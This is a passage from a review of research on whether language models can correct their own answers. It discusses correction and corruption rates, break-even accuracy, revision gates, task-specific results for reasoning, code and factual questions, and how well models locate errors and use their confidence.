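The chain fits some experiments well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (not the Yang and colleagues of earlier sections) tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five. The predictions closely followed the measured curves, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the model still converged to the same final accuracy. But their procedure suited the theory, because they asked the question again each round and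 showed the model only its latest answer, so older answers had no direct influence on the next one.

Not every result from Huang and colleagues fits a model that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at constant rates. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88% in the first round and rose to 90% in the second. Constant rates could produce those figures only if the model corrected 140% of its wrong answers, which is impossible. The model may have returned to earlier answers that were still in the conversation, although the rebound was only four answers out of 200.

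GPT-4's fall in accuracy from 95.5% to 91.5% to 89% does fit a correction rate of about 32% and a corruption rate of about 6%. Those rates would put its break-even accuracy at 85%, well below its starting accuracy. But this estimate is fragile, because one fewer right answer in the second round would have lowered the implied correction rate to 20%.

Rates also change if some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a model makes 50 slips, 60% of which it fixes in each round, and 50 errors from misconceptions, which it never fixes. The first round fixes 30 of the 100 errors. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are slips, so the second round fixes 12, and the correction rate drops from 30% to 17%. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic. In tests with up to five passes, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that the gain in information fell to almost zero after the first revision.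 Information isn't the same as accuracy, but such a sharp drop is hard to reconcile with constant rates like 30% and 5%, under which the second round would still bring about two-thirds of the gain of the first.

Reitich used a chain of calls to different models to test whether it matters how an answer came to be right or wrong. Predictions based only on the answer's current correctness were close on average, but they were off by 13 percentage points for one group of tasks. Two right answers are not always equally likely to stay right after the next revision, because one may rest on sound working and the other on a lucky guess.

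### The rates in current models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. The tasks were GSM8K; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage; and Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 BoolQ tests, 10 of 28 GSM8K tests and 9 of 26 Corr2Cause tests.

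For some models, Zhang gives the full counts of answers that changed in each direction. The break-even accuracies below follow from those counts.

| Model | Task | Initial accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
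| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models both fixed 35% of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one, but it gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to begin with. The larger one fixed 122 wrong answers and made 159 right answers wrong, losing accuracy because its starting accuracy was slightly above its break-even point. Olmo fixed a much smaller share of its errors on the same task but still gained accuracy because it rarely changed a right answer.

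Llama-3.1-8B's gain is probably inflated. It started at 17.4% on GSM8K, whereas the older Llama-2 scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the first prompt or the response limit lowered the newer model's score. At least one model in Zhang's GSM8K tests had a limit of 256 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens for its reasoning on GSM8K, and about half of its first attempts hit that limit before finishing. A second pass gives such a model more tokens to reason with, and the comparison can't separate that benefit from the benefit of reviewing an answer.

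An unchanged score can also mislead. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision. It had to decide whether to keep or change each answer, and the original stood if it gave no clear decision. It explicitly kept 869 answers and kept another 432 by default. No answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the score is little evidence of how good its revisions would have been.

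To isolate the effect of the prompt, Zhang gave 11 models the same initial answers on BoolQ with five different revision instructions. Some instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer and others encouraged it to switch, but all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch added more errors than corrections.

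Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured the same two rates in seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while o4-mini's accuracy didn't change. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that avoided losses from those that didn't.

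That figure makes sense for a very accurate model. If a model starts at 95% accuracy and fixes 10% of its errors, it breaks even at a corruption rate of about 0.5%. But the figure can't be a general threshold, since every model in the table above that improved had a higher corruption rate.

Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that had the model verify its answer first. For GPT-4o-mini, it cut the corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2% can't cause a loss of more than 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several. The prompt made little difference to models that already had very low corruption rates. A real gain requires a higher correction rate, which Liu and Meng think probably takes further training.

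The rates depend on the whole set-up, so rates measured in one set-up may not carry over to another. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from a second model, it broke 100. Reitich tested revision only on passing programs, so the results don't show whether the extra material would have helped repair the 603 that failed.

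Whether a second pass helps also depends on the mix of questions. In another experiment, one model solved arithmetic problems after seeing a second model's working. Reitich estimated the rates from problems at five levels of complexity and used them to predict results at a single level. Predictions were off by about 7 percentage points with rates averaged across all five levels, compared with about 4 when each level had its own rates. A model that improves on a benchmark with many hard questions could therefore lose accuracy on the easier questions its users ask.

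### Choosing when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and harms on others, a system could revise only when the predicted change is positive. To make that prediction, Reitich suggests, as do Liu and Meng, estimating the rates on questions with known answers and applying the formula above. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, this rule avoided an average loss of 20 points. That was an easy case, because the extra step did harm at every level of complexity and the system always skipped it under the rule.

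Zhang tried using a gate, a small classifier, to predict for each question whether revising the first answer would help. The gate uses features of that answer such as the model's confidence, the length of the response and whether it is in the right format. Because the gate decides before the second answer exists, the model generates one only when the gate chooses revision.

The gates sometimes worked well. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points on BoolQ when it revised every answer but gained 1.4 points with a gate. A perfect gate, which would have allowed all 122 corrections and blocked every corruption, would have gained 3.7 points.

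For other models, a gate helped little or did harm. Revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, but with the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. On GSM8K, revision alone raised Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0%, and the gate added only 0.6 points. Comparing the gated answers only with the first answers would have credited the gate with a gain that came almost entirely from revision.

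For each combination of model and task, Zhang also had a selector choose among never revising, always revising and using the gate. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang describes the gate and selector results as exploratory, because the surviving records don't confirm that every system was tuned and tested on separate questions. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, so a gated system does not rely on the model's judgement alone.

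Liu and Meng tested a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. It prevented harmful revisions, but having the model state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Reading a claim of self-correction

A few questions catch most of the problems in published results:

- Did an answer key or any other outside check decide which answers to revise, or when to stop?
- Did the first prompt include every instruction that the reviewer had, and did the model have enough tokens to finish?
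- Does revision beat a majority vote, or another simple method, that uses the same amount of computation?
- How many answers went from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong? On 200 questions, a gain of one point is a difference of two answers.
- What was the initial accuracy, and would the same rates still help a model that starts at 95%?
- Did the researchers choose the prompt, the gate or the number of rounds using the same questions on which they report the gain?

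## Which tasks do recent models improve by revising?

The task strongly affects how many wrong answers a revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, chosen because revision seemed to have a good chance of working on them.

One benchmark consists of logical satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "x17 is true or x18 is false", and the model has to set every variable so that all the conditions hold. An example in the paper has 19 variables, which can be set in 524,288 ways, but testing any one of those settings requires checking only 40 short conditions.

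BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, some of them multiple-choice. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level academic questions, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice ones. The other three benchmarks are word games: Wordle, Hangman and a small version of Codenames. In this version of Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three of six words and away from the other three.

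For SAT and the games, the model answered, then saw the question again with its own answer and gave a final answer. For BBEH and HLE, it also wrote a critique before giving the final answer. In Wordle and Hangman, the model reviewed each guess before playing it, so it had no feedback on that guess during the review.

The table shows scores before and after revision. The first four rows give the percentage of right answers. Wordle and Hangman scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best possible Codenames score is 3.

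| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
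| Wordle | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5 | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5 | 42.3 → 43.7 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

The last column combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study. The HLE, Wordle and Hangman scores in that column come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

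Scores rose after revision in 31 of the 35 pairings of model and task, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. SAT stands out because the models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers there and kept all 177 right ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the same model corrected 51 answers but changed 53 from right to wrong.

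The HLE gains look much less like self-correction, because a model that starts with a very low score can raise it just by answering again. Haiku started with 22 right answers out of 200. When it revised, it changed 17 of them to wrong answers and got 22 others right, for a total of 27. If those questions had five options each, random guessing would get about 40 right. Three of the other models also changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones.

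In Codenames, Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning of a problem with the prompt or the task. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score improved significantly, so frequent revision doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

### Does revision work because answers are easy to check?

Stav and colleagues think that ease of checking and the amount of reasoning a task takes explain much of the pattern. To test this within BBEH, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 tasks from 1 to 100 on both qualities. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and around 0 means they are unrelated. On tasks that scored low on both qualities, such as recommending a film, revision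 gave no gain or made answers worse.

The two judges largely agreed, but they could be making the same mistakes about which answers are easy to check. The correlation also varied widely between the revising models. For ease of checking, it was 0.68 for Haiku and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A bigger problem is that the two BBEH prompts differed. The first asked for a short answer in a fixed format and didn't invite any reasoning, while the revision prompt told the model that it could think step by step. If a model answered the first prompt without reasoning, the revision was its first chance to work the problem out. Gains would then be largest on tasks that need the most working, which matches the 0.54 correlation. This may also explain part of the other correlation, because some of the tasks that the judges rated easy to check, such as counting objects and adding up times, are much easier with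 written working.

Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts contained no extra information about the task. But the SAT revision prompt included an instruction to go through the conditions one by one, which the first prompt left out. Under the "best-possible" standard that Kamoi and colleagues propose, the first prompt should have included it. The SAT result therefore doesn't show that a separate revision was necessary, but it still supports part of the conclusion, because a model that changes almost no right answers to wrong ones must be fairly good at recognising right answers.

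The study also doesn't compare revision with another method that uses the same amount of computation, a limitation stated in the paper. A majority vote wouldn't suit SAT, where a puzzle can have several right answers, but the comparison could let a model make several attempts and keep one that passes its own check. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so repeating the first prompt would have produced much the same answer, and the results don't show what a fresh attempt would have achieved.

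Even at temperature 0, the scores contain some noise. Mistral Large changed 0.0% of its Wordle guesses on review, yet its score dropped from 1.8 to 0.3. The two runs must have differed for some other reason, so the smaller score differences in the games are weak evidence that revising helps or hurts.

Revision doesn't always improve answers that are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried several revision methods on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Checking an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic. With Self-Refine, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 39% to 26%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 85% to 52% because it changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones. Three of the four larger models in the study also got worse at sorting words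 alphabetically, which is just as easy to check.

Some of this damage may be to the format of the answers rather than their content. With another method, in which the model writes itself a checklist, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to zero. It seems more likely that the marking script could no longer find the answers than that bad reasoning made every right answer wrong. If so, DeepSeek-R1's drop may also be partly an artefact of the marking.

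Wan and colleagues got better results by dropping the critique. In their method, the model writes an abstract description of the problem, listing its variables, constraints and type, and then uses it to solve the problem again. GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 88% on the Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on word sorting. The method usually matched or beat a majority vote over three or five samples, but that comparison favours it somewhat because each round takes two model calls and each sample takes one.

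This suggests that much of the benefit of a second pass can come from approaching the problem better, with little need to judge the first answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a compatible point in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They argue that the known failures of self-correction are specific to certain models, prompts and tasks, and do not prove a general inability.

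### Programs

Code is easy to check by running it. A model that can't run the code has to work out what each line will do, which is closer to solving the problem again than to checking a SAT solution.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared revising programs with and without the results of running them. It tested seven models on three sets of Python problems, and each method revised the same first programs. Self-Debug, which shows the model what happened when its program ran, raised accuracy in 16 of the 21 pairings of model and problem set and lowered it in none. Self-Refine, which doesn't run the program, lowered accuracy in 16 pairings, raised it in four, and used more tokens.

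Outside feedback also helped in other experiments. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the errors from running their programs, and all of them improved. According to *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but mistakes in the logic or algorithm remained difficult. Reasoning models kept improving over several rounds, while the others levelled off early.

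Self-review without test results can make a model's code much worse if the prompt pushes the model to rewrite. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, tested a small Qwen model on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Its first programs were right 95.1% of the time. When a second prompt told it always to present a final function, it fixed four programs but broke 51, and accuracy fell to 66.5%. When the second prompt let it leave working code alone, it fixed two and broke none, for 96.3%. But the model also scored 96.3% with a plain single-call prompt, so even the harmless review did no better than a slightly different first prompt.

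Prajapati and Mohite report that two-call revision scored 86.2% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.0% for direct prompting. Most of this gain came from a change in the prompt. The first call used a different prompt from the direct test and already scored 85.4%, so the review added less than one point.

Repeated review doesn't necessarily produce a working program. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two smaller models repeatedly look for bugs without tests or any memory of earlier versions. People wrote the programs, so this isn't quite self-review. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time, it broke 29% of working versions per round and repaired 6% of broken ones. If those rates held, only about 17% of programs would work in the long run. In some programs, the model kept adding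 and removing the same changes, and a few alternated endlessly between a working version and a broken one. The repair and damage rates were closer together when the model rewrote the whole file.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked at which failing programs models repair. The models wrote five programs for each task, and a failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the other four had passed. Repair therefore mostly worked on problems that the model could already solve on another try, where drawing a few more samples might have worked as well. More than half of the total gain came in the first round. For 38% of the programs that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program ten times in a row. Showing the model its full history of attempts raised that figure to 49% and lowered the recovery rate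 on the hardest problems.

The critiques in that study may have been based on test results, which would make them external feedback. The recovery figures cover only programs that had already failed, so they leave out any harm that revision does to working ones. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) may also have used external feedback. Instructing models to correct their previous solution increased the number of correct programs for every model and every functional programming language tested, but if only failing programs received that instruction, it would have shown the model that they were wrong.

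### Facts, taste and writing

A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* includes about 100 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for answers that combine several facts, and averages the results over a range of models. The first answers were right 80.8% of the time. The results after revision depended on the method:

| Method | Outside tools? | HotpotQA accuracy |
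|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no revision | No | 83.3% |
| Reflexion (the model keeps notes on its earlier attempts) | No | 69.5% |
| RCI (critique, then improve) | No | 79.7% |
| Chain-of-Verification (the model writes and answers checking questions) | No | 83.0% |
| Self-Refine | No | 85.5% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 88.0% |

Without tools, only Self-Refine beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by about two points. Reflexion went from the worst result to the best once it had tools, although the researchers note that its designers built it to use them. Self-Refine's gain is some evidence that models can improve factual answers by rereading them, at least when the answers also require some reasoning. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that self-checking barely helped on plain trivia.

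The largest gain in the same benchmark deserves less trust. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If the models saw those options, something about the first prompt or the marking must have lowered their initial scores, and revising may mostly have corrected that problem. The paper also gives two different figures for Chain-of-Verification's gain on these questions, 23.2 points in the text and 18.9 in the table.

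Revision helps even less on questions of taste. In Stav and colleagues' results on BBEH tasks, it lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on detecting sarcasm, and raised it by 0.3 on humorous cartoon captions. The model can critique its answers to these tasks, but the right answers depend on other people's reactions, which it can't observe.

In longer, open-ended work, a revision can improve the quality being measured while making something else worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving the quality of AI-written code, reports that the original evidence that Self-Refine makes code more readable came from GPT-4 judging what share of the variables had suitable names, with no check that the programs still worked. In a separate test of efficiency, Self-Refine made the programs of one model, CodeLlama-70B, slower. The review found no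 study of revision for code quality that gave the unrevised alternative the same computing budget.

Stav and colleagues left out long-form writing and summarising because it is less clear what counts as a good result. None of the experiments above scored essays or translations either, so their findings may not apply to those tasks. A fair test would need a first prompt that contains all the instructions, and either readers who don't know which draft is the revision or a reference text to compare both drafts with. Codenames comes closest to such a test, since a clue is judged by the guesses it leads to, and the results there were mixed.

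### Weaker and stronger models

A model also needs enough ability to benefit from a second attempt. *More Yap Less Meaning* tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters under conditions that should have made revising easy. After a wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote itself a hint of one to three sentences that didn't reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Telling the model only that it had been wrong raised accuracy by 2.45 points, although the researchers ran that comparison on fewer pairings of model and task.

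The models retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so revising could not spoil correct answers. Some of the gain also required no insight. One task asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, yes or no, so a model told that its answer was wrong could just switch to the other one. Two of the smallest models gained about 11 points on this task after being told only that they had been wrong. Longer hints tended to help less, often because they were repetitive or strayed from the problem.

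If a model fails even when shown the answer, that is good evidence that it can't find the flaw in its reasoning, but it doesn't show that revision in general can't work. Writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a separate skill, and Li's results showed that a model can fix an answer without recognising the error.

Strong models have less to gain from revising. Gemini Pro improved by only one or two points on BBEH and HLE. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its first score on most tasks, and attributes this to checking that the model already does while producing its first answer.

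*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most capable models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each wrote and then reviewed solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems published after the models' training data ended. The models used a high reasoning setting for both steps and couldn't run the code. The comparison is fairer than most because the first prompt already asked for correctness and attention to unusual cases.

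Claude fixed three programs and broke three, so it stayed at 91.4%. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 and broke six, rising from 71.6% to 84.5%. At those rates, its break-even accuracy is about 90%, far above its initial accuracy. So a model that reasons at length before answering can still leave errors that it can fix on a second reading. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs instead, accuracy reached 89.7%, a gain of about 18 points, compared with about 13 from GPT-5.5's own review.

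Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether a second independent attempt would have done as well as a review. The review raised GPT-5.5's cost per problem from 19 cents to 31. None of these experiments include the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't known whether those models behave more like Claude or GPT-5.5 here.

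## Can models find their own mistakes?

In 2023, models seemed better at repairing their mistakes than at finding them. Tyen and colleagues asked several models to find the first faulty step in 2,186 annotated solutions, which Google's PaLM 2 had generated for five kinds of task, including word sorting and arithmetic. GPT-4 did best but was right only 53% of the time, even though human annotators with no special expertise almost always agreed with one another.

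The researchers tested whether PaLM 2 could fix its own solution when told where the first mistake was. The model rewrote that step until it differed from the original, then continued from there. On a task about tracking objects that people swap, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers and made about 7% of the right ones wrong.

Part of that gain came just from trying again, since the model still corrected 20% when it restarted from a randomly chosen step. Across the five tasks, random restarts corrected 29% to 59% as many answers as restarts from the true mistake. The true location is also external feedback, and it reveals both that there is a mistake and where it is. Even with that help, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 99% accuracy on the tracking task would fall to 92.8%.

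### Noticing an error in its own words

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own response. In the simplest case, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals and, in one version, adds that the answer is 3. In the other version, the model's response begins with that same sentence, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user but not itself, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

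Tsui calls the difference the blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a planted error is in its own text instead of the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when it is the model's own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

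Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning examples, which mostly show polished answers. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example had no words such as "wait", "but" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other, though this is probably partly because those examples are much longer. Tsui's explanation is still plausible, because reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a short round of training on such examples reduced it by 76% in one small model.

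The effect of "Wait" is harder to interpret. Every test case contained an error, so the result doesn't show how many right answers a model would change to wrong ones after the word is added.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They knew enough to catch at least that many, and possibly more. But they still missed most of the errors when these appeared to come from a user, as one would expect if the mistakes a model makes in writing and in judging overlap.

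In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce an error, and had the first model continue without being told of the change. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal $10 an hour for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5 and got $15. Llama 3.3 then pointed out that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

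Silver and colleagues describe this ability as robust, because even models without special reasoning training showed it. Their accuracy figures for GSM8K are less encouraging:

| Model | No planted error | Planted error in its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
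| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Only R1 recovered nearly all of its accuracy. The two studies disagree mostly about how to describe what models do. Silver and colleagues asked whether models recover at all, while Tsui asked whether they recover as often as they do when someone else makes the error. On GSM8K problems, Llama 3.3 70B lost 55% of its accuracy in Silver and colleagues' study and had a blind spot of 69% in Tsui's.

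The tests also give the model different opportunities to notice the mistake. In Silver and colleagues' test, the solution has barely begun, so the model has to keep working and may come across the right number again in the question. In Tsui's simplest test, the wrong answer is already complete, so the model would naturally stop there.

A third design helps reconcile them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some runs, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim in at least one of these forms significantly increased how often the model named and rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning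 hardly helped.

The final answers barely changed, though, because models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The same response can therefore count as a failure when a test looks for explicit corrections and as a recovery when it scores final answers. Models don't reliably recover this way, either. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B carried a false claim from its own reasoning into its final answer 83% of the time. Each combination had only 30 problems, and the researchers kept only those where the model had failed to flag the error unprompted.

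More recent reasoning models usually recover from errors planted in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts or random characters partway through the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with a phrase such as "let me check". When the reasoning was paraphrased with its content unchanged, the models expressed less doubt and their accuracy fell. Every model had already solved all the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can recover from misunderstanding a problem.

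### Confidence as an error detector

A model's low confidence might also signal a likely error, even if the model never points one out. A system could then revise only the low-confidence answers. Whether this works depends on resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, isn't enough. Psychologists who study people's confidence draw the same distinction.

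Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and have an average confidence of 60%. They divide their confidence differently:

| | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% confident, 30 of 50 right | 40% confident, 30 of 50 right |
| Model B | 90% confident, 45 of 50 right | 30% confident, 15 of 50 right |

Both models look well calibrated if one compares only the averages, but Model B's confidence is more useful for finding errors. Reviewing its 50 least confident answers would turn up 35 errors. The same review of Model A would turn up 20 of its 40 errors, no better than picking 50 answers at random. A model that was 60% confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be as useless for finding errors as Model A's.

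A badly overconfident model can also have confidence scores that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is 99% confident in each right answer and 95% confident in each wrong one, a cut-off at 97% would catch every error.

AUROC, a common measure of resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for Model A, 81% for Model B and 100% for the overconfident model.

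Much of this research on language models goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". With 20 worked examples in the prompt, their largest model could partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming. Larger models did better, and a model judged an answer better after seeing several of its other attempts. Judging their own answers was harder than judging other text, because models tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

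Adding worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned as assistants looked poorly calibrated, and that adjusting the temperature largely fixed this. With a true-or-false verdict, this adjustment changes the confidence figures but not their order, so it can improve calibration without making the model any better at picking out its errors.

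*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. When given the answers with no background, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 64% confident on average and right 63% of the time. But across all versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and being right was −0.015, effectively zero, so its confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation, and it was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

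These results shouldn't be generalised to mathematics or programming. Lee used only three texts, and the teenager wrote the most formal one, so formality, the obvious clue, was misleading. Confidence will look like a poor guide to accuracy on such questions, because a model that relies on the clue will be confident but wrong.

Lee also told the models the true ages and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, although it was the least accurate and most confident model when it saw the answers with no background. A model's good explanation of a mistake after it learns the true age is little evidence that it could have noticed the mistake beforehand.

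### Finding the faulty step

Progress since 2023 is clearest in locating errors. Von Recum and colleagues ran newer models on Tyen and colleagues' collection of faulty solutions. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each model identified the first mistake. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only one was trained in extended reasoning.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
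|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning training made little difference on arithmetic and object tracking but a large difference on the other tasks. However, PaLM 2 generated all the solutions, so these figures measure how well newer models find an older model's mistakes. Newer models probably have more trouble finding their own.

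The error may also have begun before the step that looks wrong. Suppose a solution to Terry's problem assumes that he eats one yogurt a day instead of two, and so calculates that he needs 30 yogurts, or 7.5 packs. A reviewer may object to the half pack, but rounding up to eight packs wouldn't correct the number of yogurts he eats each day.

In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models find mistakes. When the models read a whole solution at once, they located the first error in 46–81% of faulty grade-school maths solutions, but only 12–45% of faulty medical ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at locating medical errors, but it accepted only a third of the medical solutions that had no errors.

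The researchers' own method also checks whether each step supports the next, then tries to repair the most likely sources of the error. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's success on faulty medical solutions from 18% to 40%, but the share of sound solutions that the model accepted fell from 99% to 71%. A system that revised everything the method flagged would therefore risk making many more correct answers wrong.

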